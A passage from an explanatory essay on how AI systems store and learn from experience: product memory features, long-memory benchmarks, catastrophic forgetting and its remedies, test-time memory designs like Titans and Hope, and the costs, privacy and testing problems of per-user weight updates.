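Developers can also train a model to manage its memory. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites two systems, Memory-R1 and Mem-α, that use reinforcement learning to learn which changes to make to a memory store. Supporters of the notes approach have proposed, but not yet tested, a broader version. A model would finish a task and write notes, and fresh copies would use them on similar and unrelated tasks. The reward would depend on how well the copies did, with a deduction for long notes. The unrelated tasks would teach the copies when to ignore the notes. This training changes the model's weights, but it happens before release and teaches the model how to keep notes.

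### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI gave ChatGPT its first memory feature in April 2024. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that the feature depended on strong cues, such as a direct request to remember something. Since 2025, a background process called "dreaming" has also picked out useful details from past chats.

ChatGPT can now draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. It continually updates a summary of its memories that users can read and correct, and it searches past information only when doing so is likely to improve a response. OpenAI may also train future models on personal chats and memories if the user has left that setting on. Some of what ChatGPT remembers can therefore eventually reach the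 weights of a later model, but all users share those weights.

Claude saves memories as separate topics during a conversation, so a deadline changed in one chat is available in the next. On paid plans it can also search old conversations, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users can read, edit and delete each topic. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive information such as health, religion or politics, so it might not save an allergy that would be useful when planning a meal. As in ChatGPT, deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories made from it.

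Gemini can use past chats, which users can view or delete. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced that Gemini would remember key details and preferences from those chats. Gemini can also use the user's instructions and connected services, including Google Photos, Maps and YouTube history. Google has been introducing a switch that turns off this personalization for a single chat.

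OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries forward useful information, follows the user's preferences and stays current. A note about an upcoming birthday party, for example, is out of date once the party is over. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's own results, in which factual recall rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, adherence to preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent, and accuracy over time from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent. That is fast progress for a year, but by OpenAI's measure about a quarter of the answers that depend on time are still wrong.

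### From LoCoMo to LongMemEval-V2

Researchers long relied on LoCoMo, a 2024 test with questions about generated conversations between two people. A conversation has about 28 sessions but only about 16,000 tokens, so it fits easily into a current context window. The first LongMemEval has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant, with histories of 115,000 to 1.5 million tokens. The test includes facts that change and questions that the history can't answer.

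Neither test is much of a challenge now. Li and colleagues report 89.22 per cent on LoCoMo and 92.20 per cent on the smaller version of LongMemEval, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, found that 94 per cent of LoCoMo's questions and 85 per cent of LongMemEval's need evidence from at most two sessions. A system can therefore do well by finding one or two passages.

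LongMemEval-V2, from May 2026, tests whether memory can give an agent the knowledge of an experienced colleague. Wu and colleagues recorded agents using an online shop, its administration pages, a forum and ServiceNow, a program for managing office work. The test's 451 questions cover page layouts, the effects of actions, the steps of common tasks, recurring problems, and assumptions that hold on other sites but not on these. Many can be answered only from the failed attempts, which make up about half the recordings. Without the recordings, leading models answered at most 14.1 per cent of the questions correctly.

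Each memory system reads the recordings in order, then returns up to 200,000 tokens of evidence for each question. The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, writes every answer.

| Memory design | Correct, 25 million tokens of history | Correct, 115 million tokens | Seconds per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0 |
| Vector search over excerpts | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 |
| The same, with written notes | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2–0.3 |
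| Separate stores for excerpts, events and notes | 58.6% | 57.0% | 26–27 |
| Files searched by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 69.9% | 68.7% | 177–186 |
| The same, with instructions, an index and search tools | 74.9% | 70.1% | 108–140 |

The best system lost less than five points when the history grew more than fourfold, to over 100 times the length of a million-token window. This is good evidence that external memory can cover far more material than a context window can hold. The advantage of files is less certain than it looks in the table, because the coding agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini with extended reasoning, while the vector systems used the much smaller Qwen model for their searches. The two-minute searches also use computation and electricity.

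Finding the right recordings remains a large part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues excluded questions with false assumptions and gave Codex only the recordings that contained the answer, it answered 89.7 per cent of the rest correctly. All these scores measure knowledge of past work, and they don't show whether an agent with such a memory also does the work better.

### Outdated and deleted facts

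A memory that only accumulates becomes less reliable as people change jobs, plans and tastes. In April 2026, Uddin and colleagues tested this with Memora, a benchmark that simulates ten users over a week, a month and a quarter. A quarter has almost 2,000 conversations per user and about 1,170 changes to what the system should remember, 37 per cent of them updates or deletions. The score for an answer is:

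score = max(0, P − λ·(1 − F))

P is the share of the required current facts that the answer contains, F is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the share of all checked facts that are outdated. If a question checks three current facts and one outdated fact, an answer that contains all four facts gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, though it would get full marks on an ordinary recall test.

A-Mem's score for direct recall fell from 71.8 out of 100 after a week to 40.8 after a quarter, and even that lower score was the best of the six memory systems. On questions that required combining facts from a whole quarter, no system scored above 11. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 wrong recommendations from the best system for that task and found that 16 relied on outdated preferences.

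All six systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write their answers, so a current model would probably do better with the same notes. Even so, A-Mem beat the much stronger GPT-5.2, which scored about 23 on recall over a quarter. GPT-5.2 had no external memory and had only as much of the history as fit in its context. The users are simulated, and Uddin and colleagues expect real conversations, where people change their minds without saying so, to be harder.

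MemOps, from July 2026, uses 2,006 questions to test separately whether a system can remember a fact, forget one, update one, infer a preference from several clues, and follow a series of such changes. Hao and colleagues ask each question once directly after a conversation of about 2,600 tokens, and once with that conversation scattered through about 61,000 tokens of other chats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.6 per cent in the first case and 79.0 per cent in the second.

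Accuracy depends heavily on how much text the system retrieves. GPT-4.1-mini answered 84.5 per cent of the questions correctly when a search returned whole sessions, 79.8 per cent with the full text in its context, and 61.8 per cent when the search returned single messages. A message such as "It's only peanuts" is of little use without the message it corrects. Mem0, a product that stores short extracted facts, scored 54.3 per cent, while MemOS, which returns longer passages close to the original, scored 78.5. Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, which develops MemOS, so an outside group should repeat that comparison. Temp-LoRA, which writes the conversation into temporary weights, scored 16.2 per cent.

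Even when the conversation came directly before the question, so that no search was needed, GPT-4.1-mini reused a value that the user had asked it to forget in 26.5 per cent of the relevant cases. The value was still in the text, and the model had to ignore it. Software can avoid this by removing the value before the model sees the text, which is easier with a file or a database than with a long context. For outdated facts, the usual remedy is to date every record and check new statements against old ones. Ha and colleagues report that their version of this method handled 71.5 per cent of updates correctly on HaluMem, a test of errors in stored memories. For MemOps, Hao and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the answers and acknowledge that its judgements were somewhat unstable, so small differences between systems on that test mean little.

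### False and irrelevant entries

A wrong note can do more damage than a wrong answer in an ordinary chat because it can affect every later conversation that retrieves it. Ha and colleagues call one form of this memory contamination. In their example, a store contains the fact that ibuprofen can trigger asthma symptoms, a story about a friend whose headache ibuprofen cured, and a rule to suggest common painkillers for headaches. If a user with asthma asks whether to take ibuprofen for a headache, a search may rank the story and the rule above the warning. The system may also have turned the friend's experience into a general claim when it wrote the note.

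Ha and colleagues traced errors on LoCoMo to the step where each began. When a system answered a question that the conversation gave it no basis to answer, 97.7 per cent of the errors began when the memory was written. When the right answer was available and the system got it wrong, 63.8 per cent of the errors came from retrieval. Better search would therefore not prevent most of the unfounded answers.

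Ha and colleagues' remedy is to keep facts, events and rules in separate stores, so that a story can't overwrite a warning. Their system checks each conversation a second time for anything it missed, decides how many entries to fetch from each store for a given question, and follows links between entries. On HaluMem, it avoided false answers in 89.5 per cent of cases, which they report as an improvement of up to 28 per cent over earlier methods. Linking each note to its source also helps, because a person or a model can then check the original. ChatGPT shows such sources under some responses, though OpenAI warns that they may not include everything that shaped the answer.

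Accurate notes can also make answers worse. Models sometimes give too much weight to notes at the start of the context and, for example, mention a user's hobby in an answer about a tax form. Retrieving notes only when they are relevant to the question reduces this problem, as does training models on tasks where the notes are irrelevant. ChatGPT users can select "Don't mention this again", which makes such references less frequent but doesn't delete the information from its source.

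### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Experienced workers know, among other things, how to recognise recurring problems. LongMemEval-V2 tests this by giving the system a screenshot and a message from an inexperienced colleague who is stuck, and asking it to identify the recurring problem. With the shorter history, the best file-based system answered 48 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 82 per cent of those about page layouts. Even when Codex received only the relevant recordings, it often failed to identify the problem, answering 52 per cent of these questions correctly compared with 99 per cent of the layout questions. The published scores for recurring problems are close to multiples of 1/29, which suggests that there are only 29 such questions, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

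Written notes do help with some of this. Adding them to the simplest vector search raised its score on these problems from 21 to 41 per cent with the shorter history. Storing the recordings themselves, including the failures, would also let the model compare cases whose common feature nobody has described. But a video editor who can't explain why a cut works can supply only examples, and a model with fixed weights has to infer the pattern from them again in every new conversation.

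## The case that a model must keep changing its weights

Someone who has edited two hundred videos doesn't need to rewatch the first hundred before starting the next, because the practice has changed how they edit. Many researchers think a model's weights must change in a similarly lasting way before it can do most jobs well. The obvious way to change them is more training, but this tends to damage what the model learned earlier.

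### What practice teaches that notes leave out

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel compares giving a model written instructions to teaching the saxophone through them. The teacher sends a student away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the instructions and tries to play. Patel says nobody would learn this way, however good the instructions became, because people learn an instrument by trying, listening and adjusting. He thinks users are in the teacher's position because they can give a model only instructions.

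Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast. When he wrote an essay with a model, its early suggestions were bad, but they improved after he rewrote several paragraphs himself. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his style. Summaries didn't preserve such knowledge well. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo an improvement he had worked out with it because the summary left out the reason for the change.

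These two experiences don't show that the weights have to change. The model learned Patel's style from its context, and software that saved his rewritten paragraphs could probably restore much of what it learned. Keeping the original conversation would also have preserved the reason for the improvement. The saxophone comparison is harder to answer because playing is a skill that comes from practice, and a complete record of other people's attempts doesn't enable a beginner to play.

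In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel recalls a biologist telling him that she has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and Patel says a working day involves a hundred small tasks that require this kind of local judgement. Building a training program for each would cost more than it saved. He thinks human workers are valuable because nobody has to build such programs for them.

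Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the first essay that reinforcement learning could resemble how people learn on the job, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thinks current models are worse than people at judging their own results and at learning from few examples, but that they are improving at both. He also suspects that simple fine-tuning (further training on a modest number of examples) with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that companies just haven't made this easy to use.

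Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence, told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a person "lacks a huge amount of knowledge" and relies on continual learning instead. He imagines a superintelligent system starting out like an eager 15-year-old who knows little and then learns to be a programmer or a doctor. Its release would include a period of trial and error. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, he says, because she has a reliable sense of how well she is doing. He thinks machines could learn similarly but declined to explain how, so his argument rests mainly on the human example.

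Dupoux and colleagues describe in more detail what such a learner would need. Their System A learns by observing and predicting, and System B learns by acting and seeing what happens. A controller, System M, monitors signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, and decides when to observe, act, or replay stored episodes. Dupoux and colleagues want the machine rather than its engineers to make these choices because real situations keep changing and include rare cases that a fixed training set will miss.

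They count adaptive retrieval among the "minor variations" on a rigid system, though they don't argue that notes are useless. System M is still a sketch. They propose to improve it through simulated evolution, which would need millions of lives because each machine's entire life counts as a single data point.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) takes the opposite view, that an agent can keep learning while its base model stays fixed. The agent would use the results of its work to improve its stored knowledge and its rules for managing that knowledge. This could work well if most jobs require new combinations of abilities the model already has, but it would be less likely to work if they require abilities that no amount of text in the context can produce.

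### Why new training erases old knowledge

Transformer reports that researchers first observed catastrophic forgetting in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and that it may be worse in larger language models. A network with just two weights is enough to show how it happens.

Suppose the network's output is w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. Its old task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, and the weights (1, 1) do this. The new task is to output 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on the new task raises w₁ from 1 to 3 but doesn't change w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the output when its input is 0. The network now solves the new task, but it outputs 4 instead of 2 on the old one.

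The weights (3, −1) would solve both tasks. Training on the new examples alone won't find them, because mistakes on the old task don't add to the error that training reduces. A language model has many more weights, so there are more ways to set them that work for both old and new tasks. But many abilities depend on the same weights, and each training step takes into account only the examples used in that step.

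People forget more gradually. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, so a new memory leaves most others intact. The neocortex learns slowly and works more like an artificial network. Dupoux and colleagues describe research in which rodents' brain cells repeated patterns of activity from recent experience during pauses and sleep, much faster than the original events. Researchers have linked this replay to memory consolidation. A language model's context and notes also store new information quickly, but usually nothing transfers it to the weights of the model in use.

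### Replaying old data and protecting important weights

The simplest remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data, which is also called replay. If the two-weight network trains on both tasks together, its weights move towards (3, −1), because training now penalises mistakes on the old task too.

Replay takes extra computation. If half of the training text is old, the update processes twice as many tokens as it would with the new text alone. A sample of the old data may be enough, so developers don't necessarily have to repeat all the original training. But they need to have that data, and a company adapting an open-weight model often doesn't have the text its developer used. A provider that wanted to replay users' conversations would have to store them.

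Elastic weight consolidation needs no old examples during the new training. It makes changes to important weights more expensive by adding a penalty to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

total loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ_i* is its value after the old training. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how important the weight was for the old task. To calculate it, the program measures how strongly a small change in the weight affects the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to an answer, squares the result and averages over many examples. Σ adds up the penalties for all weights, and λ sets how much they count relative to the new task.

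In the two-weight network, both weights mattered equally for the old task, so let F be 1 for each. With squared error as the loss and λ = 2, the best solution is (2, 1). The network outputs 3 on the old task, where 2 is correct, and 2 on the new task, where 3 is correct. The penalty has halved the damage to the old task, but the network has only half learned the new one. It doesn't reach (3, −1) because the formula penalizes each weight separately and doesn't account for how a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Fisher values that covered pairs of weights would fix this, but a model with billions of weights has far too many pairs.

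As a model learns more tasks, the penalty also protects more weights and leaves less room for new learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop. This algorithm regularly resets a few little-used units so that the network can go on learning. But the resets address the loss of the ability to learn, which is a different problem from forgetting, and his claim would need to be demonstrated on a large language model that remains in use.

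### Limiting what an update can change

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. The model uses W + B·A in place of a table of weights W, where B and A are the smaller tables being trained. In Llama 3 70B, some of the original tables have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they have 262,144 numbers in total, or 1/256 as many. Additions to two tables of this size in each of the 80 layers would take up 84 megabytes at 2 bytes per number. The key-value cache takes up the same space for only 256 tokens.

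Removing the addition, which researchers call an adapter, restores the original model exactly. While the adapter is in use, however, the model can get worse at old tasks, because B·A affects its response to every text. The adapter's small size also limits what the model can learn from it. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for corrections but wouldn't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. With several adapters, the software has to choose the right one, and adapters can conflict when combined.

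Adapters may also be a poor place to store individual facts. Temp-LoRA, which stores conversations in an adapter, did badly on the MemOps test described earlier, but that is only one method, and better training might improve the result.

Sparse memory fine-tuning adds a large table of memory slots to the network, and each token uses only a few of them. Training updates only the slots that the new material uses much more than ordinary text does. A fact about a new colleague is meant to change slots that have little to do with French grammar. The hippocampus similarly uses groups of neurons that overlap little. The method's success depends on how well the slots separate different kinds of knowledge.

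Self-distillation limits the change in the model's behaviour instead. One copy of the model, the teacher, has a document or demonstration in its context, and another, the student, has only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. A common loss for this is:

Σ p · log(p / q)

Here p is the student's probability for a possible next token, q is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is zero when the two copies agree. Where the document doesn't affect the teacher's predictions, they agree from the start and the weights hardly change, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the document would also train the model to imitate the document's wording. But if the teacher can't infer from the document what a good macrophage slide looks like, the student won't learn it either.

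*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites research in which repeated fine-tuning reduced models' domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Even successfully correcting a single fact can harm unrelated abilities, and small losses add up when updates are frequent.

### Networks that learn while they read

These remedies still require a separate training run after the model has collected new material. Test-time training instead changes part of the network while the model reads. It replaces the fixed-size table of the linear layers described earlier with a small neural network whose weights serve as the memory. The program trains this network on the incoming text, using a task that needs no human labels, such as reconstructing part of the input.

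At Google, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combined such a memory with ordinary attention. Attention handles the current stretch of text, and the memory network stores what came before. For each new token, the model derives a key k_t and a value v_t, as attention does, and checks how well the memory can produce the value from the key:

ℓ = ‖M(k_t) − v_t‖²

M is the memory network before the update, and the loss ℓ is the squared distance between its output and the correct value. The model then updates the memory:

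S_t = η_t · S_{t−1} − θ_t · ∇ℓ

M_t = (1 − α_t) · M_{t−1} + S_t

The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction and size of the change to the memory's weights that would increase the error fastest, so the update moves them the opposite way. Behrouz and colleagues treat the gradient as a measure of surprise, because a token unlike anything in the memory usually produces a large one. S_t combines the new surprise, scaled by θ_t, with earlier surprise, scaled by η_t, and α_t is the share of the old memory that fades.

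Suppose the memory is a single number, 0.5, which the model multiplies by the key. The next token has a key of 1 and a value of 2, so the memory returns 0.5 and the loss is (0.5 − 2)² = 2.25. The gradient is 2 × (0.5 − 2) × 1 = −3. Let the earlier surprise be 0.1, with η = 0.5, θ = 0.1 and α = 0.02. The calculation is then:

S_t = 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.35

M_t = 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.84

If the same key comes up again, the memory returns 0.84, which is closer to the correct value of 2. If the following token contains no surprise, half of the 0.35 carries over and the memory rises to about 1.0. Behrouz and colleagues added this carry-over because people tend to remember a whole period around a surprising event. When the subject changes, the model can set η close to zero and drop the earlier surprise.

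Before release, the model learns through ordinary training how to derive keys and values and how to set η, θ and α. Afterwards, only the memory and the running surprise change. To recall something, the model passes a query through the memory without updating it. *Decision Titan* (2026), which uses the design to learn from recorded decisions, describes three ways to connect the memory to attention. The memory can add recalled information to the current text, filter the output of attention, or act as a separate layer before attention.

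Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans outperformed both recent models with linear layers and transformers with the same context window. It came close to transformers that could attend to the entire text, and it could handle texts of more than 2 million tokens. The largest model had only 760 million weights and was trained on 30 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, Titans stayed above 90 per cent accuracy at a million tokens on BABILong, a test that requires combining facts scattered through a long text. These are good results for such small models, but they measure memory for one long text, and a new user or task would replace that text.

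*ATLAS* (2025), a related design that measures surprise over a stretch of text, uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test-time training" because typically no skill carries over to a new context once the memory is cleared. A provider could save each user's memory network and reload it later. Unlike a key-value cache, the network would stay the same size, but new information would compete with old for space.

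In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built a small version of Google's Titans because Google had not published its code and had left several design details unclear. The model read text in chunks, typically 32 to 128 tokens long. On a film recommendation test, each system's score was the average of one divided by the rank it gave the correct film. The memory raised the score from 0.342 to 0.437, but BERT4Rec, an established recommendation model, scored 0.445. In temperature forecasting, the memory on its own had a slightly lower squared error than the best comparison model, 0.487 against 0.493.

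They also tested whether the memory could keep learning after training by freezing the rest of the network and updating only the memory on news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further updates slowly made it worse. They suggest that the frozen part couldn't adapt to the changed memory because it kept producing the same keys and values. In this experiment, the memory helped the model within a text but produced no useful learning beyond it. The model was small and read short chunks, so the result doesn't show how a large one would behave.

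The training data may be part of the reason. Books and long documents rarely show somebody trying a task, failing, getting feedback and doing better, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn which of its own experiences are worth storing.

### Fast and slow weights in Hope

Google followed Titans with Nested Learning, an approach that updates different parts of a network at different speeds. Hope, the model Google built to test it, has several blocks of weights that keep changing during use, though more slowly than the context. For illustration, one block might update every 1,000 tokens, the next every 100,000 and the slowest every 10 million. The fast blocks pick up new information, while the slower ones preserve older knowledge because they change less. Hope also replaces attention with a version of the Titans memory that can adjust its own rules for storing information as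 it reads.

The largest Hope model had 1.3 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens. It did better than standard transformers on several language tests, but ordinary attention was better at exact recall from short texts and at finding a fact hidden in a long one.

Google tested forgetting with two languages, Manchu and Kalamang. It took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, replaced the feed-forward layers with blocks that update at different speeds, and trained the result on another 15 billion tokens. The model learned to translate one language and then the other from material it was given. With in-context learning alone, it lost much of its ability in the first language after learning the second. With three levels of updating blocks, it came close to the score of a model that had learned only one. This test is more relevant to Patel's argument than a search for hidden facts,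 although a worker has to keep many more than two skills.

Bing Liu, who co-wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning is probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". He pointed out that people still prepare the data, whereas a human-level learner would have to collect its own and work out what problem to solve. Chris Paxton, who works on robotics, thought Hope was far from useful beyond toy tasks. Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher on both projects, doubted that what he had described was enough for continual learning.

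### A separate model for every user

If each user's experience changes the weights, each user ends up with a different model. If each user had their own copy of Llama 3 70B, batching could no longer spread the energy needed to read the weights across users, so each token would use much more energy. This is a serious problem for designs like Hope, in which nearly all the weights can change.

Adapters avoid most of the problem. A server with 32 users could still read the 140 gigabytes of shared weights once, then read 32 adapters of 84 megabytes each. That adds 2.7 gigabytes, or about 2 per cent. Engram, a start-up founded by Stanford researchers, plans to offer frequently updated models of roughly this kind. Its co-founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, say in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that they train adapters on a team's documents and conversations. They are starting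 with teams because teams have more material and organize it better than individuals do, and they want to offer personal models later. According to CTech, Engram's design separates reasoning from memory so that a model can adapt to new data within seconds or hours.

Their best argument for using weights is that a search helps only if the model knows what to search for. Lin gives the example of a model that sees what one colleague is researching and remembers related work elsewhere in the company, though nobody has asked about it. The earlier nut allergy example raises the same difficulty. Knowledge in the weights can influence an answer without a search, provided training has made the right connection.

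Biderman also says that a trained model can answer a question in 100 tokens when a leading model would need 100,000. This would save a great deal of electricity, but it is the company's own claim, made in an interview published by one of its investors. His comparison with caches is also misleading. He says the cache for one Wikipedia article of a few tens of kilobytes takes about 80 gigabytes. An article of 40 kilobytes has roughly 10,000 tokens, and the cache for them takes 3.3 gigabytes in Llama 3 70B and about 9 megabytes in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, not counting the small fixed cache that DeepSeek's model keeps for recent tokens.

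The energy used for training must be subtracted from the savings. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. For a 70-billion-weight model, one pass over 100,000 tokens, roughly a day's reading and thinking, therefore takes 4.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. An H100 running at the speed Meta achieved would need 105 seconds and about 20 watt-hours. Training an adapter takes somewhat less, but a good update may require many passes, old data for replay and exercises generated from the new material. If these multiplied the work by 100, each user would need 2 kilowatt-hours a day, and 100 million users would need about 73 terawatt-hours a year. A law firm could easily pay for this training for each of its teams, but a company offering a free chatbot probably couldn't provide it for every user.

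### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers test a model before releasing it and assume that users will get the same model. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, warned at Davos that if a model keeps learning after release, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". Users could also deliberately teach it racist or dangerous behaviour. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that a system with more freedom to explore is harder to keep to its intended goals. They suggest that people should be able to audit the controller that decides what the system learns, and to intervene.

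Developers could keep more control by updating in batches, because they could test each new version and return to the previous one if something went wrong. A commenter on Patel's first essay, who had helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, described companies gradually moving from weekly to daily fine-tuning, partly on data from the model's work. Patel also expects early versions of continual learning to be flawed and to improve gradually. A provider could practically test one shared model every week, but could do little more than run automatic checks on a million personal adapters.

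The choice between shared and personal weights also affects privacy. An adapter used by only one person keeps that person's information away from other users, as long as the software loads the right adapter for each user. But Patel expects the greatest benefits when many copies of a model do different jobs and combine what they have learned. That would require putting lessons from one customer's work into a model that others use, which could expose private information because language models sometimes reproduce text they were trained on. Biderman would like workers who change jobs to take their models' skills with them without taking company secrets, but he offers no method for separating the two.

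Deletion is even harder. A user can erase a note, but once training has spread a fact across an adapter, nobody can easily find the numbers that hold it. The provider could delete the entire adapter and train a new one without the unwanted material. For a year's 36 million tokens, a single pass with a 70-billion-weight model would take about ten and a half hours on an H100 and use about 7.4 kilowatt-hours. A company might accept that after a legal request, but it would be too much work to repeat every time somebody wanted a chatbot to forget a remark.

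So supporters of weight updates still want notes for some information. Biderman says constantly changing facts are hard to store in weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* favors external memory but considers weights attractive for well-tested knowledge and skills that an agent uses often. A dated note would suit the sister's allergy, while an editor's sense of timing might belong in the weights. Biderman says the general problem of deciding what a model should internalize is unsolved, and a system that learned on its own would have to make that decision for every new experience.

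## Do today's systems improve with experience?

Supporters of longer contexts, stored notes and weight updates disagree about where a model should keep its experience, but they all expect that experience to improve its work. Most direct tests of whether it does are from 2026.

### Recalling a fact and getting better at a task

The essay *Continual Learning* gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. A log file would fix that, but a robot that only keeps a log will go on watering the fern beside the radiator as often as the other plants, however dry it finds the soil. A robot that learns will water that fern more often, and will check the soil sooner when somebody puts another plant near a radiator. Recall benchmarks such as LoCoMo test only whether a system can recall past information. To test for learning, researchers have to give a system a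 series of related tasks and measure whether doing the earlier ones improves its performance on the later ones.

A system is a continual learner if its experience in use changes it in a way that outlasts the current task, it does later tasks better than it would have without that experience, and it keeps most of its earlier abilities. It needn't keep all of them, since people also lose skills they don't use. The change can be in the weights, a saved context, a file of notes or the software around the model. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, takes a similarly broad view. It treats when, where and how a system changes as open choices, whereas older research assumed that learning meant training the weights in a separate stage, on data from outside.

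Testing whether a system improves with experience requires comparing it with the same system without that experience, because a strong model can score well on every task in a series without learning from any of them.

### A memory score of zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, based on a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. Both scored 0 out of 10 for long-term memory storage.

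Four of those ten points are for remembering associations, such as a person's name or a user's preferences. Three are for remembering the gist of something, such as the main conflict in a film the user showed the system last weekend, and three are for recalling something exactly, such as a grocery list. Most of the examples therefore test recall over hours or days. Only a few, such as formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week, require the system to work differently because of what it learned.

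The framework is a list of tasks that anybody can check by hand, and *Continual Learning* points out that Hendrycks and colleagues give little detail on their scoring. ChatGPT already had saved memories in 2025 and could probably have repeated a grocery list from an earlier chat. But Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and retrieval as "capability contortions", which use a strength to cover up a weakness, and they suggest an adapter that continually adjusts the weights as one possible remedy. The score of zero therefore seems to depend partly on what they were willing to count as memory, and supporters of stored notes would count more things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats as an open question whether such tests measure the same thing in machines as in people, given the differences in memory, tools and prompts.

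Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally, because a system that can't retain anything between sessions loses only 10 points out of 100. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead and recommend publishing each ability's score alongside it.

Newer models probably have no widely used score on this scale. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the 2025 table. Memory features have improved since GPT-5, so the zero score is weak evidence about current products.

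### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on six series of tasks with 301 items in total. The items in each series share a hidden structure that a model can't have learned in training, and a system that discovers it should do better on later items. Two or three experts reviewed each series to check that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

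| Series | Items | What there is to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including those that are silent at the moment |
| Software repair | 19 bugs | Where things are in two Python projects and how to run their tests |
| Medical studies | 20 datasets | How patients' traits affect survival from an invented disease |
| Database questions | 40 questions | What obscure table and column names mean |
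| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent |
| Furniture sales | 12 forecasts | Growth rates and price effects in three cities |

Conditions can change within a series. After 20 database questions, for example, a migration renames one table, splits a date column in two and adds a price column. The system has to detect that some of its information is out of date.

Each system works through the items twice, once keeping its experience from earlier items and once starting fresh on every item. The gain is the score with experience minus the score without it. In the database series, the system may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer earns 1 minus the fraction of those 15 queries the system used, and a wrong answer earns 0. If a system starting fresh needs six queries to answer correctly, it scores 0.6. If it remembers which table holds the product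 reviews and needs only three, it scores 0.8, so the gain is 0.2.

To compare series with different scoring, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the largest gain the system could have made:

normalized gain = (average with experience − average without) / (maximum − average without)

Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.205 on the database questions without experience and 0.551 with it. The gain of 0.346 was 43.6 per cent of the maximum possible gain of 0.795.

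The next table averages the results over all six series. Its reward column shows how well each system did with experience, on a scale where GPT-5.4 without experience scores 0 and the maximum is 100. A system with "full context" keeps its entire history if it fits in the context window. A system with a "notepad" writes and updates its own notes. Mem0 retrieves the ten most relevant of its stored facts at each step, while ACE revises a playbook after every item. Claude Code and Codex summarize their history when it gets long. The fourth column comes from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page.

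| System and model | Reward (%) | Gain in the paper (%) | Gain on the leaderboard (%) | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | 24.1 | $30 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | 24.1 | $39 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 22.4 | $18 |
| Full context, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 18.9 | $18 |
| Full context, Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 19.5 | 19.5 | $50 |
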